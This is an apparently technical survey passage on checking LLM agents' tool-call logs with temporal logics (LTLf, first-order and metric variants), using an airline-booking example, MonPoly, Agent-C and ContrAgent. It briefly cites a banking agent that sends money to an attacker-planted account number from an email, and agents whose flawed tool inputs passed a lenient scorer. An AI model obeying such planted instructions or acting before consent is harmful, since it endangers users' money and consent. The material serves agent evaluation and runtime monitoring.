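Agreement rates can mislead in a similar way. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge that saw the full tool trace with a program that tested whether the agent's answer was grounded in that trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the program 20.9%, and two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The figures also imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both, so most of the answers the judge accepted failed the program's test. The disagreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

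### Judges with tools

The judges discussed so far used only the text they were given. An agentic judge can gather more evidence, for example by running a search or querying a database. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools and access to the environment in 155 tasks involving web search, files and databases, and office software. F1 rose by an average of 0.13, to 0.72, compared with judges without tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the gains from such judges uneven.

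Programs can still be more accurate than LLM judges when the requirement is exact. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the verdicts of an agentic judge and a hand-written program with those of human annotators on 120 computer-use tasks. The program agreed with the annotators on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed with them on 95. The program read the application's state directly, while the judge worked from screenshots and sometimes had to infer what they didn't show.

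Access to the environment wouldn't help with T2, though, because T2 leaves the same database as T1. The judge would need a tool that works on the log. A short program could list the positions of the updates and confirmations and test whether a confirmation came before each update. Current models can write such a program easily, and it would spare the judge the remembering and comparing that caused trouble in the experiments of Alamdari and colleagues. They leave LLM-written monitors to future work, including how reliable the monitors would be and how much human supervision they would need. AgenTest already uses checks of this kind, but its precision figures don't cover them separately.

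*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, was designed to divide grading between programs and an LLM judge. It tests customer-service agents in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance. The programs check the order of events, the agent's permission to use each tool, and whether the details the customer confirmed match those submitted. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge handles requirements that depend on meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises. In one task, a bank customer disputes a transaction and the agent must explain that the bank needs written confirmation. The programs can test whether that explanation came before the agent asked the customer to approve the filing.

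Across seven models, 582 of 840 runs reached the right outcome, but only 116 of those passed every process check. The failures include errors in wording and permission as well as order, so ordering errors alone don't explain the gap.

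## Writing rules about order in temporal logic

A program can check the order of events only if someone has stated exactly what the order must be. The airline's first rule, that the agent makes no update before the customer confirms it, is clear enough for T1 and T2. It is less clear whether a run with no confirmation and no update passes, or whether one confirmation covers two updates. Writing the rule as a temporal-logic formula gives each question one definite answer, although the writer can still choose the wrong formula.

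The approach goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which reduced the usual notions of a correct program to two, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout an execution, such as two processes never using the same printer at once. Eventuality means that something must happen later, such as every print job finishing. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the language that came out of this work, describes executions that never end, so it suits an operating system better than a customer-service conversation, which does end.

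Thirty years later, Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst (2007), in *DECLARE*, used LTL to describe business processes. Their software let users state rules such as "every room service must be billed" by picking a template from a list, without seeing the formula. Business processes end, as agent runs do, and researchers had often applied LTL to such finite sequences without much discussion of how their finite length affected the logic. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out the differences and called the finite version LTLf. *DECLARE* directly motivated the agent-grading language in *AgentLTL*.

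### When a formula is true

LTLf formulas are built from propositions, such as `confirm`, which are true or false at each step of a trace. The positions in a trace are numbered from 0 up to a last one, and each has its own set of true propositions. The table gives the truth conditions, with φ and ψ standing for any formulas.

| Formula | Name | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| `p` | proposition | `p` is true at *i* |
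| `not φ` | negation | φ is false at *i* |
| `φ and ψ` | conjunction | φ and ψ are both true at *i* |
| `X φ` | next | position *i* + 1 exists and φ is true there |
| `φ U ψ` | until | ψ is true at some position *j*, at or after *i*, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j* |
| `F φ` | eventually | φ is true at *i* or at some later position |
| `G φ` | always | φ is true at *i* and at every later position |
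| `φ W ψ` | weak until | `φ U ψ` is true at *i*, or `G φ` is |

F, G and W are abbreviations. `F φ` is short for `true U φ`, and `G φ` is short for `not F not φ`. The arrow means "if … then", so `φ → ψ` is false only where φ is true and ψ is false. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

T1, for example, has authenticate at position 0, read at 1, propose at 2, confirm at 3, update at 4 and notify at 5. `F notify` is true at every position. `X read` is true only at position 0. `(not update) U confirm` is true at position 0 because confirm occurs at position 3 and update does not occur before it.

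The definition allows several propositions to be true at once. Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* that work on business processes usually also assumes that exactly one event happens at each step. The examples here make the same assumption. Without it, some rules are more lenient than they look. If a log put the confirmation and the update in the same step, `(not update) W confirm` would be true, because it forbids updates only at steps before the confirmation.

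Propositions in agent-grading tools don't always mark when an event happens. In *AgentLTL*, the built-in predicate `Called(notify)` is true at every position if the agent sends a notice anywhere in the run. `G(Called(update) → F Called(notify))` would therefore pass a run in which the only notice came before the update. An evaluator who wants the notice to come afterwards needs a proposition that is true only at the step where the call happens.

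### Templates for common rules

Rule authors seldom need to write rules from scratch. In *Declarative Process Specifications*, Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) trace DECLARE's core templates to a catalogue of patterns that engineers used to verify many kinds of system. Here are six of them, applied to the airline's events.

| Template | Formula | Plain reading | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
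| Existence | `F notify` | The agent sends at least one notice | update, notify | update |
| Absence | `G(not update)` | The agent never makes an update | read, decline | read, update |
| Precedence | `(not update) W confirm` | No update happens before the first confirmation | confirm, update | update, confirm |
| Response | `G(update → F notify)` | Every update has a notice somewhere after it | update, read, notify | update, notify, update |
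| Succession | `((not notify) W update) and G(update → F notify)` | Every update has a notice after it, and no notice comes before the first update | update, notify | notify, update, notify |
| Immediate response | `G(update → X notify)` | The event right after every update is a notice | update, notify | update, read, notify |

A single notice after two updates satisfies the response rule, because each update doesn't need its own notice. This may be what the airline wants. Pesic and colleagues make the same choice in their hotel example, where every room service must be followed by a bill but the receptionist can bill several at once.

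Precedence doesn't pair events one-to-one either, so `confirm, update, update` satisfies `(not update) W confirm`. This is reasonable for authentication, because the customer's identity doesn't change during the conversation, but too lenient for confirmation, because a customer who agreed to one bag has not agreed to the agent's next update. DECLARE's stricter alternate precedence template requires a new confirmation before each update. It still doesn't check that the customer agreed to that particular change. To check this, a rule must be able to refer to the booking. T1 to T4 contain at most one update each, so simple precedence is enough for them.

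### The three rules on the four runs

The airline's rules use two of the templates:

1. `(not update) W confirm`
2. `(not update) W authenticate`
3. `G(update → F notify)`

| Run | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| T2 | **violated** | satisfied | satisfied |
| T3 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| T4 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

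T2 has its update at position 2 and its only confirmation at position 4. Rule 1 holds only if a confirmation occurs with no update before it, or if the run contains no update. T2 meets neither condition, so rule 1 is false at position 0. Rule 2 holds because T2 begins with authentication, and rule 3 holds because the notice at position 5 comes after the update.

None of the formulas includes `read`, so neither T3's early lookup nor its second one affects the result. T3 satisfies all three rules because the authentication is at position 1, the confirmation at 3, the update at 5 and the notice at 6.

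T4 contains neither a confirmation nor an update, so rule 1 holds through the `G` half of weak until. Rule 3 holds because `update` is false at every position, which makes the "if … then" true everywhere. This is vacuous satisfaction, and it becomes a problem when an evaluator turns the verdicts into a score.

### Why strong until fails T4

The ordinary until, often called strong until, is wrong for rule 1 because `(not update) U confirm` is true only if a confirmation happens at some point. The English word doesn't require this: "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed" doesn't promise that anyone will pay. T4 has no confirmation, so the formula is false, and an agent that respected the customer's refusal fails. T1, T2 and T3 each get the same verdict from this formula as from the correct one, so an evaluator who tested the rule only on customers who agreed would not notice the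 mistake.

Rule 2 has the same problem, although T4 doesn't show it. If a customer only asks how many bags the fare includes, the agent may have no reason to authenticate anyone. With strong until, a run without authentication would fail Rule 2 even if the agent made no updates.

Strong until, `φ U ψ`, means the same as `(φ W ψ) and F ψ`, so it combines a rule about order with a requirement that the second event happen. It is usually better to write these separately. If a task can't succeed without a confirmation, the evaluator can add `F confirm` for that task, and the report will then show whether the agent acted too early or never got a confirmation.

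Shadow, a tool for testing agents, uses weak until for its "must call before" rule because strong until would wrongly flag runs in which neither call occurs, according to *Finite-trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTLf)* in its documentation. In the lecture slides *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, Patrizi instead writes out the two allowed cases for a robot that needs permission to enter an area: either it stays out until it has permission, or it never enters.

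The `Before` predicate in *AgentLTL* is false if either call is missing, so `Before(confirm, update)` would fail T4. This isn't a problem in that study's benchmark, which derives each rule from a correct run containing both calls. But the predicate would be wrong for a task in which the customer is free to refuse.

### What changes at the last step

If T1 stopped right after the update at position 4, `F notify` would be false there because the log has no notice at or after that position, so rule 3 would be violated. With infinite sequences, the same log would be only the beginning of a run, and a notice could still follow. Alamdari and colleagues define their formulas over infinite sequences and allow a third value, "not violated or satisfied yet", for such cases. Anyone grading with LTLf has to know that the log is complete. If a step limit cut the run off just before the notice, rule 3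 would still be violated, and the evaluator would have to decide whether to blame the agent.

Because a trajectory ends, "next" also has two versions. Strong next, the `X` in the table, is false at the last position, whatever formula it applies to. Weak next, written `Xw` here, is true at the last position and agrees with `X` everywhere else. Strong next is right for a duty such as "send a notice immediately after every update", because if a run ends with an update, the notice for that update was never sent.

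For alternate precedence, weak next is right. Chiariello and colleagues write that template as follows, here with the airline's events:

`((not update) W confirm) and G(update → Xw((not update) W confirm))`

After each update, the ban on updates starts again from the next step. If a run ends with an update, there is no next step for the ban to apply to. Strong next requires a next step, so it would fail that run even if the customer had confirmed.

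The formula `G(update → not X update)` forbids two updates in a row. `G(update → X(not update))` is equivalent in ordinary LTL, but in LTLf it also fails any run whose last event is an update. In published templates, Di Ciccio and Montali put the negation outside the next operator, while Patrizi's slides put it inside, even though the plain-language reading beside the formula only forbids the two tasks from being next to each other.

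Tools can also differ in how they treat the end of a trace. In Shadow, the rule that the agent must call a tool exactly once becomes `F a and G(a → X G(not a))`. Under De Giacomo and Vardi's definition, this formula is false if the only call is the last event, because `X` is false there. Shadow passes the run because it adds a position after the end of the trace, where every `G` formula is true. Passing the run is sensible for this rule, but an evaluator who copied the formula into another checker could get a different grade.

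An agent that crashes before doing anything leaves an empty trace, which has no position 0 at which to evaluate a formula. De Giacomo and Vardi's definition doesn't cover empty traces, but *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) extends the logic to them. Under the convention in *AgentLTL*, a `G` formula is true on an empty trace.

Some formulas mean something different on a finite trace than on an infinite sequence. On an infinite sequence, `G F p` means that `p` keeps recurring forever. On a finite trace, it means only that `p` is true at the last step. This is because `F p` must be true at every position, including the last, where it requires `p` at that position, and `p` there makes `F p` true at every earlier position too. `F G p` also means only that `p` is true at the last step. An evaluator might write `G F notify` to require that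 the agent keep the customer informed, but an agent that sent only one notice, at the end of a long conversation, would pass. T1 would also pass because its last event is a notice, but it would fail if the agent added a closing goodbye.

Two reasonable rules can also become impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the airline added a rule that after every notice, the agent must record the notice in the reservation, and that this record counts as an update. Every update would then need a later notice, which would need another update, and so on. An infinite run could satisfy both rules by alternating forever, but a finite run with one event per step can satisfy them only if it contains no updates or notices, so every agent that changed a booking would fail.

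### What a set of rules offers over a fixed workflow

A set of such formulas is a declarative specification, which states what every acceptable run must satisfy and leaves all other choices open. The usual alternative is a workflow that describes how to carry out the process step by step. Pesic and colleagues call this approach imperative and argue that it leads designers to specify too much. Suppose an office requires only that activities A and B never both happen in the same case. In DECLARE this takes one constraint. A workflow designer would typically add a decision step that chooses between A and B, work out the conditions for each choice, and fix when the decision happens, none of which was in the original requirement.

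The airline would have the same trouble with reference trajectories, each of which is a workflow with a single path. Four of them were not enough to accept T3, but the three formulas accept it without any condition for repeated lookups. If the airline gave the agent a seat-map lookup tool, it would need new references for runs that used the tool, but the rules could stay the same.

A declarative specification has the disadvantage of permitting everything its writers forgot to forbid. In Pesic and colleagues' example, a hotel must charge every guest who checks out. A guest who leaves without checking out breaks no rule, even though the hotel may never get paid. In the baggage example, an agent that greeted the customer and ended the conversation would satisfy all three rules. The rules therefore need to be combined with a test of whether the agent did the job, such as a final-state check or,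 when the customer wants to go ahead, `F update`.

Rules can also interact in ways that are hard to see, as the rule about recording notices did. Di Ciccio and Montali discuss these hidden dependencies as a known weakness of DECLARE. A workflow diagram shows the permitted paths directly, but someone reading a set of rules has to work out which runs satisfy all of them at once.

### What LTLf can and cannot express

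LTLf can express exactly the properties of finite sequences that first-order logic can express. These are the properties that can be stated using "for every position", "for some position", "earlier than", the propositions true at each position, and "and", "or" and "not". Rule 3, for instance, means that for every position with an update, there is some later position with a notice. Rule 1 means that for every such position, there is some earlier position with a confirmation.

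Formulas can also set a fixed minimum or maximum on how many times an event occurs. `F(update and X F update)` means that there are at least two updates, and its negation means that there is at most one. Higher limits use the same method with longer formulas.

LTLf cannot express that something happens an even number of times. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of a trace with an even number of steps, which means an even number of calls if every step is a call. This could matter for a tool where one call places a hold on a reservation and the next call removes it. If the hold was off at the start, it is off at the end exactly when the agent has made an even number of calls. No LTLf formula can test this from the calls alone, because the number of calls has no upper limit.

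One way around this is for the log to record whether the hold is on after each step, so that a formula only has to refer to that proposition at the last position. Another is for the evaluator to use a more expressive language. Regular expressions can describe sequences of even length, but they have no direct way to write "not" or "and", so combining several rules is awkward. De Giacomo and Vardi propose LDLf, a logic that includes both regular expressions and those connectives. Deciding whether any trace can satisfy a given formula is in the same complexity class for LDLf as for LTLf.

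### Whether a short Python assertion would do the same

An engineer might reasonably ask why the airline needs a logic at all. If `trace` is a list of events, rule 1 takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def first(event):
    return trace.index(event) if event in trace else len(trace)

assert first("confirm") <= first("update")
```

A missing event counts as coming just after the end of the trace. Like the formula, the assertion passes T1, T3 and T4 and fails T2. An assertion for Rule 3 would be about as short. Python can also test whether a number is even, so it can express more than LTLf.

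There is evidence that temporal formulas are easy to get wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a survey of how people understand LTL, found several recurring misconceptions. For example, some respondents may have thought that a formula could start to apply partway through a trace. Specialists make mistakes too. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of `U` swaps its two arguments, although their formal definition is correct. Chiariello and colleagues had to edit two DECLARE formulas to match the usual meaning of the constraints. One was the formula for chain precedence, which allows B only immediately after A. The version in Patrizi's slides, `G(X b → a)`, accepts a trace that begins with B, because it tests only events that have a step before them.

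Python doesn't remove these traps, however. If the programmer writes `<` instead of `<=` in the assertion above, T4 fails because the confirmation and the update are both missing and therefore tie. The assertion has become strong until. The programmer still has to decide what happens when neither event occurs, and that decision now depends on a comparison sign that a reviewer could easily overlook.

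Named templates help more than either notation. An author who picks "precedence" from a list doesn't need to remember whether it uses weak until, and a library can provide the template as a formula or as a Python function. The benchmark in *AgentLTL* suggests how much such functions can express. It generates six types of rule, including rules about the order of two calls, the number of calls and their arguments, and none needs `G`, `F` or `U`. Five types use named predicates, and the sixth compares a call's arguments directly with the expected ones. The language also lets users put their own Python-style tests inside a formula, so an evaluator can use temporal logic for order and code for everything else.

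The clearest advantage of formulas is that a program can analyse them before any agent runs. To find the conflict in the airline's rules about notices, a program can join all the formulas with "and", add `F update`, and test whether any trace satisfies the result. If none does, no agent can make an update without breaking a rule. Di Ciccio and Montali describe this test, as well as tests for redundant rules. In the worst case, the known algorithms take time exponential in the length of the combined formula. But no algorithm can do this analysis for arbitrary Python functions, so whoever writes them would have to try examples instead.

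A formula can also be used to check unfinished runs. If a program ran the Python version of rule 3 after every step, it would fail T1 between the update and the notice, when the agent had done nothing wrong. The programmer would have to write separate code to distinguish a notice that has not come yet from one that can no longer come. A general-purpose tool can work out this difference from the definitions of the formula's operators. *AgentLTL* uses the same rules to grade finished runs and to check calls before they execute, but it checks rules such as `F notify` only at the end of the run.

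A few tested Python functions would serve the airline about as well as formulas for three rules that it checks only after each run. Formulas become more useful as the number of rules grows. AgenTest worked with 369 rules for three agents. Many of those did not concern order, but nobody could check so many for conflicts by eye.

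## Rules about particular objects and elapsed time

Suppose a customer has two bookings, A and B, and agrees to an extra bag on A, but the agent adds it to B. The airline's first rule, `(not update) W confirm`, is satisfied because a confirmation came before the update. The proposition `update` is true whichever booking the agent changes, so a formula that uses it doesn't distinguish a change to A from a change to B.

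The airline could use separate propositions for each booking, such as `confirm_A` and `update_B`, and copy the rule for each one. τ-bench's airline database has 2,000 reservations, so this would require 2,000 copies, and nobody could write one in advance for a booking the agent creates during the run.

### One rule for every booking

First-order temporal logic gives propositions arguments. `update(B)` is true at a step where the agent updates booking B. A variable such as `x` can stand for any booking, and a quantifier states how many bookings the rule is about: `forall x` means "for every x" and `exists x` means "for some x". The repaired rule is:

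`forall x. G(update(x) → once confirm(x))`

For every booking, an update requires an earlier confirmation of that same booking. The operator `once` looks backwards, unlike those in the previous section. It is one of three common past operators:

| Formula | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|
| `previous φ` | position *i* − 1 exists and φ is true there |
| `once φ` | φ is true at *i* or at some earlier position |
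| `φ since ψ` | ψ is true at some position *j*, at or before *i*, and φ is true at every position after *j*, up to and including *i* |

The arguments of `since` are easy to put in the wrong order. The operator table in *Maris* (2025), a system for enforcing privacy policies on groups of LLM agents, swaps their meanings.

Without variables, `G(update → once confirm)` gives the same verdict as `(not update) W confirm` on every trace. The past version avoids the choice between strong and weak until because a run with no updates, like T4, satisfies it automatically. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026), a monitoring library, allows only past operators, so each result depends only on events that have already happened.

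The grader checks the quantified rule once for each booking, with that booking in place of `x`. The trace satisfies the rule only if every check passes.

| Trace | `x` = A | `x` = B | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm(A), update(A) | satisfied | satisfied, no update | satisfied |
| confirm(A), update(B) | satisfied, no update | **violated** | **violated** |
| confirm(A), confirm(B), update(B) | satisfied, no update | satisfied | satisfied |

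Variables can also link a call to data from an earlier tool result. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which a banking agent makes the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, and send money. In the first run, the agent sends the money to a supplier who appears in the past transactions, and in the second, to an account number that an attacker planted in an email. Only the first run satisfies the rule `forall p. G(transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))`, where `known_payee(p)` is true when account data lists `p` as a sender or recipient.

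Matching the booking may not be enough. If the customer agrees to one bag for $50 and the agent adds two for $100, both events still concern booking A. The airline can add arguments for the number of bags *n* and the price *p*:

`forall x, n, p. G(update(x, n, p) → once confirm(x, n, p))`

Kekatos and colleagues likewise propose that an approval of a payment should cover only the exact payee and amount.

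### One confirmation for each update

Like simple precedence, the repaired rule lets one confirmation cover any number of updates, as long as they concern the same booking. To require a new confirmation each time, the airline can write:

`forall x. G(update(x) → previous((not update(x)) since confirm(x)))`

The part inside `previous` is true when the customer has confirmed a change to `x` and the agent has not updated `x` since then. The rule needs `previous` because `not update(x)` is false at the update itself, so without `previous` the rule would reject even a properly confirmed update.

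Here is the rule on a longer trace, with the last two columns showing whether each booking has an unused confirmation after the event.

| Position | Event | Check at an update | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | confirm(A) | | yes | no |
| 1 | confirm(B) | | yes | yes |
| 2 | update(A) | A was "yes" at 1: allowed | no | yes |
| 3 | update(B) | B was "yes" at 2: allowed | no | no |
| 4 | update(A) | A was "no" at 3: **violation** | no | no |

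The alternate precedence template from the previous section, which has no variables, would already reject the update at position 3 because there are two updates with no confirmation between them. A rule that doesn't distinguish between bookings can therefore make a grader too strict as well as too lenient.

The new rule doesn't count confirmations. If the customer agrees to a bag and then to a seat change on booking A, and the agent then makes both changes, the rule rejects the second change. To allow both changes, `x` should stand for an individual change with its own identifier instead of a booking.

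### How a checker handles "for every"

A program checks these rules by collecting the booking numbers that occur in the trace and testing each one. It doesn't need to test every possible number, because a booking that the agent never updates can't violate either rule.

MonPoly, a widely used checker, does this by searching for violations. As Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain, the program works with the negation of the rule and returns the values that make the negation true. For the first quantified rule, the search is:

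`update(x) AND NOT ONCE confirm(x)`

The search returns B on the trace where the agent changed the wrong booking, so the evaluator learns both that the run failed and which booking was affected.

When a rule requires something to happen to every object, it may cover objects that never appear in the log. Suppose the agent must cancel all of a customer's bookings before closing the account. If it never looks up booking C, C may not appear in the log, and a checker that tests only logged values will pass the run. The evaluator has to supply the list of bookings from the database. Even when the log is complete, the result can depend on how the logic defines "every". In *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013), a variable ranges only over values at the current position in the log, whereas an earlier logic it discusses uses one fixed domain throughout.

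Unseen values can also make a formula impossible to check. Basin and colleagues consider a policy that a manager must approve every published report within six days. If a rule's author writes `publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)` and leaves the manager `m` without a quantifier, MonPoly treats the rule as applying to every `m`. An unapproved report then violates it for infinitely many possible names, and the program rejects the formula. The search for violations has to put `EXISTS m` inside the negation, so that it looks for reports that no manager approved:

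`publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)`

Quantifiers also increase the memory a checker needs. For the rule about unused confirmations, the program keeps a list of bookings, adding one when the customer confirms a change and removing it when the agent updates the booking. The list can grow with the number of bookings, whereas a rule without variables needs a fixed amount of memory however long the log is. Rules with several variables may need lists of combinations. For example, 100 bookings and 100 payment cards can form 10,000 pairs. In the worst case, MonPoly's memory use is polynomial in the length of the log read so far. This growth is unlikely to matter for a customer-service conversation. In a case study with Google, a team used MonPoly to check logs with over 26 billion events by splitting them into slices.

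A more serious problem is that quantifiers make it harder to check rules for conflicts before any agent runs. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, satisfiability is undecidable for first-order temporal logic, so no algorithm can determine, for every set of quantified rules, whether any trace satisfies them all. An evaluator can still check a given trace against suitable formulas. An evaluator can also replace the variables with one or two example bookings and analyse the resulting ordinary formulas, which would be enough to find the conflict between the airline's rules about notices, for instance.

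### Adding time limits

The airline might decide that a confirmation is valid for only ten minutes, since fares change. The rule becomes:

`forall x. G(update(x) → once[0,600] confirm(x))`

The interval is in seconds, so `once[0,600] confirm(x)` is true if the customer confirmed a change to `x` at most 600 seconds ago.

| Events | Age of latest confirmation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 confirm(A), 10:04 update(A) | 4 minutes | satisfied |
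| 10:00 confirm(A), 10:15 update(A) | 15 minutes | **violated** |
| 10:00 confirm(A), 10:12 confirm(A), 10:15 update(A) | 3 minutes | satisfied |

The first two runs have the same events in the same order, so no rule about order alone can separate them.

This language is metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL. "Metric" means that it measures time, and "first-order" means that it has quantifiers over objects. Each position in a trace has a timestamp and a set of facts true there, such as `confirm(A)`. Each temporal operator can have an interval, and an operator without one has no time limit. For example, `once[a,b] φ` is true at position *i* if φ is true at some position *j* ≤ *i* whose timestamp is between *a* and *b* time units earlier than that of *i*. In `φ since[a,b] ψ`, the interval limits how long ago ψ was true.

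Kekatos and colleagues tested timed rules with MonPoly on logs they wrote themselves, because the three agent benchmarks they studied don't record real times. One rule allowed a data export only if consent was at most 24 hours old. The export passed when the consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old. It also passed when someone had renewed the consent 10 hours earlier.

The closing bracket of an interval determines whether the endpoint counts, so `[0,600]` includes a confirmation exactly ten minutes old and `[0,600)` does not. Basin and colleagues use both forms for the same policy, writing a 30-day window as `[0,30)` in the formula and `[0,30]` in the program's input.

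Combining the time limit with the rule about unused confirmations is also tricky. The obvious way is to add the interval to `since`:

`previous((not update(x)) since[0,600] confirm(x))`

But `previous` moves the evaluation back one event, so the program measures time up to that event instead of the update. Suppose the customer confirms at 10:00, the agent rereads the booking at 10:09 and updates it at 10:20. The confirmation was nine minutes old at the previous event, so the run passes even though the confirmation is 20 minutes old when the agent acts on it. The two requirements should be separate:

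`forall x. G(update(x) → (once[0,600] confirm(x) and previous((not update(x)) since confirm(x))))`

This works because an unused confirmation of `x` is always later than any used one, so if any confirmation of `x` is recent enough, the unused one is too.

Intervals can also set deadlines. `forall x. G(update(x) → F[0,300] notify(x))` requires a notice about the booking within five minutes of each update. MonPoly accepts "eventually" only with an upper limit, so it would reject the airline's third rule. For a finished log, Basin and colleagues suggest using a limit longer than the log, though they warn that the new formula isn't always equivalent to the original.

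Time limits require more memory. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), an untimed past operator needs a constant amount of memory, while a timed one needs a set of time intervals that can vary in size. The ten-minute rule is a simple case because the checker has to store only the latest confirmation time for each booking. If a confirmation had to be between one hour and one day old, the latest one might be too recent while an earlier one was valid, so the checker would have to store several confirmation times.

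### Two rule languages for agents

Agent-C and ContrAgent, two systems for enforcing rules on agents, take different approaches to objects and numbers. ContrAgent also grades finished runs.

| | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | first-order | LTLf, without quantifiers |
| Matching objects | compares the arguments of two calls | compares an argument with a stored value |
| Facts outside the log | reads them from the tools' data | depends on what it observes or has stored |
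| Numbers | arithmetic and comparisons | counts, totals and arguments, compared with fixed limits |
| Elapsed time | no time operator | a test outside the formal model |

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system designed around a few predicates, including `Before`, `After` and `Seq`. Someone writing a rule fills in two calls and the conditions on their arguments, and the system translates the rule into first-order logic with explicit positions. For example, a `Before` rule for cancellations requires that for every position *t* with a cancellation, there is an earlier position *t′* with a confirmation of the same order. In the published rule, the confirmation must also name the cancellation tool. Agent-C takes confirmations from a special tool that the agent calls, so the rule can't establish whether the customer agreed.

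Agent-C rules can also use `state(...)` to run read-only functions that the tool developers provide. One rule allows the agent to open an order only if the database lists the authenticated customer as the order's owner, a fact that might never appear in the log. Agent-C records the values these functions return just before each tool call. An evaluator with only an ordinary log would have to reconstruct them.

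Each of Agent-C's ordering predicates relates only two calls, which is too few for the rule about unused confirmations. Consider two traces about the same booking:

- confirm, update, confirm, update
- confirm, update, update, confirm, update

Only the second trace breaks the rule. But in both, every update has an earlier confirmation, every confirmation has a later update, and the same pairs of events occur in the same orders. If the arguments, outputs and tool data are also the same, every Agent-C formula has the same result on both traces. The airline could solve this by numbering the confirmations, requiring each update to include a confirmation number, and forbidding two updates with the same number.

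*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) keeps ContrAgent's logic simpler. At each event, the program uses that event and the counters and values it has stored to evaluate conditions such as "the refund is at most $42" or "the agent has made at most two transfers". Each condition becomes a true-or-false proposition, so the temporal part is plain LTLf. A limit of two transfers is written `G(Cnt(transfer) <= 2)`, where `Cnt` is the number of calls so far.

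To match bookings, ContrAgent can store the confirmed booking number and compare the update's argument with it. This works for one booking at a time. If the customer confirms A and then B, a program that keeps only the latest number will reject a valid update of A. The program's author would need to store a value for each booking, which `forall x` does automatically.

ContrAgent's rules for τ²-bench omit requirements that depend on facts in the database. Agent-C could read those facts through `state(...)`. ContrAgent handles elapsed time with a test called `Since(a)`, which gives the time since event *a* and is unrelated to the `since` operator. Xiao and colleagues treat `Since(a)` as an addition to the software and leave time out of the formal model.

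## Turning an agent's log into events a rule can read

A rule such as `(not update) W confirm` refers to updates and confirmations, but an agent's log contains function names, JSON and ordinary sentences. Labelling marks which of the rule's propositions are true at each step of the log. The monitor reads only these labels, so a labelling mistake can make the verdict wrong.

Alamdari and colleagues define a labelling function as anything that takes the history of a run up to a given step and returns the propositions that are true at that step. It can be a few lines of code, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. Some propositions depend only on the latest step. For example, a successful call to `send_notice` counts as a notice whatever came before it. Other propositions also depend on earlier steps, as when a customer says "yes" and the labelling function needs the question to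 interpret the answer.

### Labelling T1 step by step

For T1, labelling works like this:

1. A program goes through the log in order and joins each tool call to its result. The 11 entries become seven steps: three messages and four completed calls.
2. At each step, the labeller tests every proposition.
3. If a rule has variables, the labeller also copies the arguments the rule needs, so the update becomes `update(K7QX2M)`.
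4. The labeller lists the true propositions at each step, in order, and passes the list to the monitor.

The tests might be:

| Proposition | True when | Entries in T1 |
|---|---|---|
| `authenticate` | `verify_identity` returns `verified: true` | 2–3 |
| `read` | `get_reservation_details` returns a reservation | 4–5 |
| `propose` | the agent describes a change with its price and asks for a yes or no | 6 |
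| `confirm` | the customer agrees to the change the agent has just proposed | 7 |
| `update` | a tool that changes bookings reports success | 8–9 |
| `notify` | `send_notice` returns `sent: true` | 10–11 |

A program can run four of these tests by reading tool names and results. `propose` and `confirm` depend on what people and models write.

Even a test on a tool call requires a choice about whether failed calls count. `authenticate` should require success, because otherwise an attempt with the wrong postcode would satisfy the airline's second rule. For `update`, the answer depends on the rule. A ban on early updates should count failed attempts, because an agent that tries to change a booking too early has acted wrongly even if the tool refuses. The duty to send a notice should arise only if the change went through. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that guides agents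 through written procedures, likewise uses one proposition for a call to book a flight and another for a successful booking.

Another choice is which tools a proposition covers. If the evaluator maps only `update_reservation_baggages` to `update`, an agent can change a customer's flight without asking and still pass. When AgenTest extracts a rule, it has a language model check whether the rule's wording also applies to tools not yet linked to it. Quan and colleagues require a supporting quotation for each added tool, and the system checks that quotation against the source.

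Labels should also reflect a call's arguments. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer for the SOP-Bench benchmark checked only results. In the benchmark's patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up details such as insurance status and passes them to a registration tool. The simulated tool returned the right answer whatever inputs it received. Among the runs that the scorer counted as successes, 68% of those by Qwen3 and 48% of those by Llama 3.1, both small models, contained a registration call with inputs that didn't match the lookups.

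Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether to keep steps where no proposition is true, such as the customer's opening request in T1. Anand and colleagues keep them as empty positions. Dropping them is harmless for the airline's three rules, but it can cause errors with a rule about the next step. Suppose a notice must come immediately after every update, and the agent looks something up before sending the notice. If the labeller has no proposition for the lookup and drops that step, the run wrongly passes because the notice appears to come right after the update.

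Yao and colleagues forbid agents to message the customer and call a tool in the same turn, which makes logs easier to label. When agents break this rule, as they often did in AgenTest, the labeller has to split the turn into separate steps.

### When a confirmation is a sentence

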